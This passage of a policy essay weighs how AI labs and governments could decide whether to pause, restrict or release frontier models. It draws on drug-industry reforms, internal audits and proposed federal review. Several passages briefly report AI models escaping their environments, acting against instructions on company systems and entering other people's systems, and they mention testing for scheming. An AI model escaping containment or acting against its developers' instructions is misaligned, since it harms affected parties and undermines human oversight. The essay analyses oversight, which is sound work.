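The companies may also have gained from stopping. Nolan observes that they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left. With share sales approaching, a visible pause might reassure investors and do the companies little harm. But the publicity was not all good, because some investors preferred less talk of danger and OpenAI's announcements revealed that its models had escaped.

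A model withheld from the public can still be dangerous inside the company. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes an Anthropic model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intends to use only internally. Such a model can't help an outside criminal unless someone steals it, but it could still act against instructions on Anthropic's own systems, as OpenAI's models did in July.

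In OpenAI's favour, its precautions imposed real burdens. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. The safeguards on Astra also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work. No outsider can check the total burden, but a company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen something less burdensome than monitoring every use of Astra with tools.

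Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means labs giving themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, and that the length of a pause is the wrong measure. This is right in principle, since two weeks spent fixing the problem are worth more than six months of waiting. The standard and who judges it therefore matter more than the length of the pause. Measured by safety, the August pause did less well than the cancellation of GPT-6.1, because another model got onto the internet soon after the pause.

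OpenAI disclosed some events more promptly than others. It announced the warning about Astra within a day, though the model had no public launch date and OpenAI could have said nothing. It revealed the September incident after five days. But it took three weeks to report that training had resumed on October 1, and both companies described some of their summer pauses only after most of the work had restarted. Outsiders need to know about a planned restart beforehand if they want to argue that it is too early.

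The halts show that labs can stop, since they ended training runs, delayed a flagship model and cancelled another when staff found specific faults. But no lab has yet given up a highly capable model for long while a competitor was ahead and no incident had embarrassed the lab. Mythos Preview comes closest to a counterexample on the last point, because Anthropic withheld it before that summer's incidents. However, Anthropic believed it was the most capable model it had built, and partners were already using it.

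### What happened inside the companies

The public knows what the companies decided but very little about how they reached those decisions. Jain gave the reasons for the GPT-6.1 cancellation, which suggests that the safety staff supported it. Her account does not establish whether they proposed it, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, or whether anyone responsible for research or sales argued for an October launch. OpenAI had reorganised its safety teams that summer, so it would be especially useful to know whether Jain had to persuade colleagues or everyone agreed once they saw the results.

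Whether anyone defended the model matters for predicting the next decision. If the evidence was so bad that nobody did, the case shows only that OpenAI can stop when stopping is uncontroversial. If a champion made a good case and lost, the process is stronger than its critics think. The same uncertainty applies to the restart on August 28. A record of who thought the new controls were ready, and who did not, would help show whether the weak filter in September was a surprise or a known risk.

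It is also unknown how often managers refused staff requests for a halt, so the seven halts can't show how readily the companies stop.

METR's investigation at Anthropic may produce better evidence of this kind. Anthropic says it has agreed to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, including to records from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with it. These powers are closer to the Rogers Commission's than any in the earlier AI cases. But METR is investigating how the models came to enter other people's systems, and it may not ask who wanted to pause afterwards.

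## Which drug-industry mechanisms could work in AI safety decisions

The halts of 2026 depended on what a few executives thought at the time. Drug companies designed their reforms to improve decisions no matter who was in charge, and five of their mechanisms might help AI labs: written criteria, rival plans, independent valuation, a separate test unit and rewards for bad news. A sixth, recording forecasts and scoring them later, would help a lab check whether the other five were working.

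### Where the two industries differ

A drug company that pursues a bad drug loses mostly its own money, so it benefits from a better estimate of the drug's chances. AstraZeneca dropped weak projects without being forced to. When an AI lab releases a dangerous model, most of the damage falls on other people, so a more accurate estimate of the danger may not change what the lab does. A mechanism that only improves information therefore has to be combined with a rule about whose losses the decision-maker must count.

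Drug companies also find out about many of their false gos, because a drug that doesn't work usually fails in Phase III. AI labs learn about common faults even faster. OpenAI, for example, began correcting the sycophantic GPT-4o update within three days. But labs learn very little about rare disasters. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance that a release will cause serious harm at 0.2%, and another puts it at 1%. The chance of no disaster in 20 such releases is 96% if the first group is right and 82% if the second is. Twenty releases without a disaster are therefore very weak evidence for the lower estimate, although managers may well take them as proof of it.

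AstraZeneca started 76 drug programmes even in its leaner years, while a frontier lab has only a few leading models at a time. SmithKline Beecham's panel could cut one drug's budget because the money would earn more if spent on another. A lab can make the same comparison before a large training run, when several projects need the same chips. But by the time of release, the lab has already spent the money and may have no other model ready to sell.

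Decisions come much faster at AI labs than at drug companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major frontier models appear about every 110 days. A six-week review would take up more than a third of that time, but would add little to a two-year drug trial. Labs therefore need short reviews, or reviews that begin during training. But a lab can try a new procedure several times a year, whereas AstraZeneca had to wait years to see whether its reform had worked.

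Unlike a drug candidate in a company's freezer, an AI model can do damage before release, as soon as staff let it run code, as the Hugging Face breach showed. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. They reviewed how several industries control dangerous products, including new drugs, but concentrated on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they considered closer to AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly harm can spread. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs may therefore be a better guide to controlling internal use than drug companies are.

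Finally, a regulator can refuse to approve a drug that a company's own gates wrongly let through, but an AI lab can't rely on anyone to catch its mistakes. The US government has begun to intervene in releases, but it has not published the standards it applies.

### Written criteria and rival plans

Labs already have written criteria in their safety frameworks. Most of these specify how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger protections. AstraZeneca's five questions were about something else, the strength of the case for each project, and a lab could add questions of that kind:

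- Who tried to get dangerous behaviour out of the model, with what tools and for how long?
- What result would have shown that the safeguards were inadequate, and did anyone look for it?
- What has the model done in internal use that staff did not expect?
- Which testers disagree with the recommendation, and why?

If the labs had had to answer the question about disagreement, Google's senior leaders would have seen the Bard reviewers' recommendation, whatever the reviewers' director thought of it. Someone at OpenAI would also have had to write down what bothered the testers about GPT-4o.

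Criteria fail when a company rewrites them just before applying them or answers them in vague terms. A team can also train a model to do well on the tests that the criteria mention. The drug-industry evidence is stronger for criteria than for any other mechanism, although AstraZeneca and Pfizer changed too many other things at the same time for anyone to isolate the effect of their criteria.

AI labs sometimes consider alternatives to a full release. OpenAI prepared an earlier version of GPT-4o as a fallback, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of the public. They did so when time was short or someone had seen a danger. Under SmithKline Beecham's rule, the team would write several plans for every model before anyone estimated the plans' value, and preferably before anyone announced a release date.

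A team that wants a full release can undermine the practice of writing alternative plans by making the alternatives unattractive, so someone outside the team should be able to add one. A cautious plan can also be less safe than it looks if the company keeps using the model freely internally. The evidence from SmithKline Beecham is weak because the $2.6 billion gain was a forecast. But writing two more plans takes only a few days, so a lab doesn't need much evidence to justify trying the practice.

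### Independent estimates and separate testers

Outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research already test models for the labs. They usually report what a model can do or how it behaves, and the company then judges how dangerous that is. To copy independent valuation, a lab would have to ask a second group to estimate the same risk as the project team before seeing the team's figure. SmithKline Beecham used the method mainly to check earnings forecasts. A lab needs it more for forecasts of harm, which are less certain and which the team has more reason to understate.

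The outsiders' estimate is of little use if they have only a few days with the model, and they may soften it if they want the lab to hire them again. SmithKline Beecham's experience is weak evidence for this mechanism because the company adopted rival plans at the same time.

A separate test unit goes further, because its staff choose and run the experiments themselves. The labs' own safety testers come closest to this, but their careers often depend on the executives who want the model finished. A unit like Lilly's Chorus would have its own copy of the model and a guaranteed share of computing power, and its staff would not move to the product team after a launch. Given the pace of releases, the unit would need to start work during training.

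Such a unit may know too little about the model to find its weaknesses, as NASA's safety staff knew too little about Marshall's boosters. It may also find weaknesses and be ignored, so the lab should have to respond to the unit's findings in writing before releasing the model. The lack of evidence that Chorus produced more medicines matters less for AI safety, where the unit's purpose would be to find faults.

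### Rewards for bad news and scored forecasts

The closest thing AI labs have to a reward for bad news is the bug bounty, a payment to outsiders who report a flaw. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta's bounties cover factors that could contribute to a catastrophe. Employees who report a serious danger have some legal protection, which limits what they can lose by speaking up but doesn't reward them for it.

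A lab could pay staff for running a decisive test, whatever the result. But an employee with $2 million of stock loses $20,000 if a delay lowers the price by 1%, and a bonus of a few thousand dollars would not offset that. A very large bonus would encourage false alarms. Ending promotions for launches may help more. Of the five reforms, paying for tests has the weakest evidence from the drug industry, consisting of a few anecdotes and Levitt and Snyder's untested model.

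Scored forecasts start from something labs already do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold, but there is no public record of how accurate they have been. A simple way to keep one is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose a builder gives a 10% chance that outside testers will break a safeguard within 30 days, and a safety tester gives 60%. If the safeguard breaks, the builder scores 0.81 and the safety tester 0.16. If it holds, the builder scores 0.01 and the safety tester 0.36. One question is weak evidence of who forecasts better, but with ten questions per release and a release every 110 days, each forecaster would answer about 33 a year, enough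 to start showing whose estimates deserve more weight.

The forecasting questions have to concern fairly common events, because disasters are too rare to use for scoring forecasts. Someone who forecasts common events well may still be poor at judging the chance of a catastrophe. A team might also avoid looking for a fault it had predicted would not occur, so people outside the team should determine whether it did.

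None of the drug reforms came with a published record of forecasts and results. The best support for keeping such a record comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists get prompt feedback on thousands of predictions and their estimates of the chance of rain are generally reliable.

| Mechanism | Nearest practice at a lab | Main change needed | Likely way to fail | Drug evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
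| Written criteria | Capability thresholds | Add questions about the quality of the evidence and about dissent | The lab rewrites them or answers vaguely | Moderate, but other reforms happened at the same time |
| Rival plans | Occasional fallback plans and limited releases | Require several plans for every model before valuing any | The team writes hopeless alternatives | Weak, though the mechanism is cheap |
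| Independent valuation | Outside testing | A separate estimate of risk, made before seeing the team's | Too little access, or dependence on the lab's fees | Weak |
| Separate test unit | Internal safety testers | Its own computing power, experiments and careers | Ignorance of the model, or no influence | Moderate for finding failures faster |
| Rewards for bad news | Bug bounties | Pay for decisive tests, whatever the result | False alarms, or bonuses too small to matter | Very weak |
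| Scored forecasts | Unscored forecasts of dangerous abilities | Record them, then publish the results | Easy questions, or biased judging | Almost none |

### A release decision at a redesigned gate

An invented example shows how these mechanisms depend on one another. A lab has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and the team has written three plans. A full release would earn the lab $300 million after the remaining costs. A limited release to vetted customers would earn $200 million. Retraining the model to refuse dangerous requests more often would delay the launch and reduce earnings to $140 million.

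If criminals used the model for a major attack, the damage would be $20 billion. The builders put the chance of this after a full release at 0.2%. A group of outsiders, who had not seen that figure, put it at 1%. Both groups think a limited release would cut the chance to a fifth of what it would be after a full release, and retraining would cut it to a tenth. The table shows the value of each plan in millions of dollars after subtracting the expected damage.

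| Plan | Earnings | Net value, builders' estimate | Net value, outsiders' estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full release | 300 | 260 | 100 |
| Limited release | 200 | 192 | 160 |
| Retrain | 140 | 136 | 120 |

The lab's rules name the chief risk officer as the person who decides. This officer neither built the model nor chose its launch date.

At an ordinary gate, the team would present only the full release, and the officer would approve it because it is worth 260 on the builders' estimate. Switching to the outsiders' estimate would not change the decision, because a full release would still be worth 100 and the only alternative would be to abandon the model. Asking for three plans but keeping the builders' estimate would not change it either, because the full release would still come out best. The officer would choose a limited release only with both the extra plans and the outsiders' estimate.

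Even then, the written criteria must require the officer to count everyone's losses, not just the lab's. If the lab expects to bear only a tenth of the damage and counts only that share, a full release comes out ahead using the outsiders' figures, at 280 against 196 for a limited one.

The officer still has to choose between the two estimates. A limited release is better than a full one if the chance of an attack exceeds 0.625%, and retraining is best above 3%. Averaging the estimates gives 0.6%, which would narrowly favour a full release, by 180 to 176, but it ignores why the estimates differ. Perhaps the outsiders gave the model better hacking tools than the builders consider realistic. Testing the model for a week with tools that criminals already use might resolve the disagreement, though the delay would cost $10 million.

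If the officer thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, the test is worth running. The lab would choose a full release worth 260 if the builders were right and a limited one worth 160 if the outsiders were. The average is 210, or 200 after paying for the test, compared with 180 for deciding at once. The officer should write down beforehand which plan will follow each result, so that neither group can reinterpret the result.

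Real tests rarely settle such a question, and nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point. If the result is unclear, the officer might choose the limited release. This would cost the lab 68 if the builders were right and save 60 if they were wrong, so a full release looks slightly better on these figures alone. But the lab can't undo an attack, and it can recover some of the 68 by widening a limited release later.

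The chief executive could still override the officer, but would have to give the board the reasons before the launch. The lab would also record both groups' forecasts of more common events, such as how soon someone would bypass the safeguards, and use how accurate they were to judge how much to trust each group next time.

### Auditing how a lab decides

A lab could adopt all of this on paper and then ignore it. Listed companies and financial firms commonly have internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work in practice and report to its board rather than to the managers they check. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier lab could set up an internal audit department. It might examine the models, the security systems around them, or the company's decision-making, including its release gates and controls on overrides.

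Audits of decision-making are, in their assessment, the least expensive and disruptive of these, and the findings stay valid longest because committees change less often than models. The auditors could tell a board how often executives had overruled safety reviewers, but they would not decide whether to release a model. In Bard's case, they could have compared the risk assessment before and after the director's edits, which no outsider has been able to do.

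In-house auditors are easier to trust with secrets than an outside firm, but they are less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists. They also repeat an earlier warning that real independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. Their paper compares designs but has no results from a lab that has tried one.

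Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how its managers make safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend that the leading labs soon move to the second level, which gives auditors more confidential information and a broader view of the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the lab, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

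Labs would normally pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that labs can't shop around for favourable terms. They also want waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditing firms, and research into other ways of paying auditors. Some contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that already assess models, and these groups could benefit from more auditing. These contributors also know from experience how much access such work requires.

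The proposal would let audit findings expire when the facts behind them change. Labs now release models so often that an annual report on one model would soon describe a product the lab had replaced, but a finding that executives routinely ignore their reviewers might remain true for years.

### A gate before internal use

None of the six mechanisms would have prevented the Hugging Face breach if OpenAI had applied them only at release. Stix and colleagues want labs to test a model for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) before anyone uses it internally. They propose that each company create a team and an oversight board to supervise internal use and enforce the rules. Access would depend on what each person needed. The lab would also describe the model's abilities and safeguards in a system card, written before internal use and shared with selected staff and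 government agencies.

The Future of Life Institute similarly recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it becomes widespread. A lab could use the redesigned gate twice, first for its own staff and later for customers. At the first gate, the plans might be to give the model to every engineer, give it to a small team without internet access, or keep it isolated for more tests.

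Both proposed bodies would belong to the company, so senior managers could still pressure them. Sharing the system card with a government agency would also help by creating a record outside the company before the model is in use. Without that record, outsiders may not learn that a model exists until something goes wrong.

### Government review before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The National Security Agency runs the tests, which are classified, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

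The order states that it does not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, reports that another company had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. Anthropic restored Fable 5 after 19 days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the United States has no clear public process for restricting a model.

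Two weeks after the Commerce Department's order, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because a company may be afraid to refuse a request that the government calls voluntary.

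Officials completed the detailed framework in August. It covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempts American models that anyone can download, according to Ramkumar's (2026) Wall Street Journal report, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The White House still had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite their September agreement, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

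This secrecy removes one of the main benefits of having a regulator. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, an approver does better by announcing its standard in advance, but unpublished rules can guide only the companies that officials have briefed. Outsiders also can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its developer was on good terms with the White House. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and right want the government to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

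### Proposals to make review compulsory

The main proposals differ over whether the reviewer could stop a release. In June OpenAI proposed a compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models. Under this plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). An understaffed agency would therefore have little effect. Anthropic proposed a system closer to aircraft safety regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

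Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed private reviewer with continuing access to their records, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026). The reviewer would assess whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If the reviewer found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

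The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. The act would cover internal use, unlike the executive order's pre-release review.

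But the FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a release. Sexton notes that it never requires anyone to decide, before a release, whether to block the model. To stop a developer, someone would have to establish an imminent danger, much as Thiokol's engineers had to show that the seals would fail. The FDA, by contrast, requires a company to show that its drug is safe and effective before selling it.

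The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the act because it combines two outside checks. A licensed reviewer would judge whether a company's safety framework was adequate, and an auditor would check whether the company followed it. Under current state laws, a company can comply by following a weak framework. The act would make that harder, although companies would still pay the reviewers.

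The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). In August, after the Hugging Face breach, one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Sexton wants a stricter system, in which no developer could release a frontier model in the United States until a reviewer had judged it safe. The reviewer would be CAISI or a licensed private firm, and CAISI's budget would rise from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. He accepts that a government agency could be slow or open to political interference, and that private reviewers might approve whatever the labs paying them submit.

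### Slower releases and rivals without gates

Every review that delays a good model also delays its benefits. If a model can help defenders find and repair software flaws, a month's delay leaves those flaws open for longer. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* warns that American limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. It also quotes OpenAI's view that government control of access should not become "the long-term default".

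Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes:

reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of the delay

In the invented release decision, a serious attack would do $20 billion of damage, so a month's review costing $50 million must cut the chance of an attack by at least 0.25 percentage points to break even. If that chance is 0.2%, as the builders estimate, even a perfect review would not be worth it, but if it is 1%, as the outsiders estimate, the review would only need to remove a quarter of the risk. Governments and labs should therefore reserve long reviews for models with the most dangerous abilities. They can also reduce the cost by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

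The objection about rivals is strongest when only one lab adopts a gate. A drug company doesn't lose American customers to a competitor that skips Phase III, because the FDA requires the same evidence from every company that sells there. A compulsory review of frontier models would similarly stop a less careful American lab from gaining an advantage. It would work less well against foreign labs, since nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The present framework also leaves a gap in the United States, because it exempts American models with downloadable weights.

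Compulsory review may also protect the largest companies from new competitors. Khan compares the cost of audits and evaluations to a toll that a start-up must pay when it reaches the frontier. To avoid this, the FRONTIER Act requires a licensed reviewer only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI-related development spending of at least $10 billion over three years. But a smaller lab with a very dangerous model would then face lighter checks.

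These objections apply mainly to gates that hold back a finished model. Staff can write rival plans and record forecasts while testing is still under way, and a separate unit can begin its experiments during training. These measures mainly require staff time and computing power, so a lab worried about its competitors could adopt them without waiting for a law.
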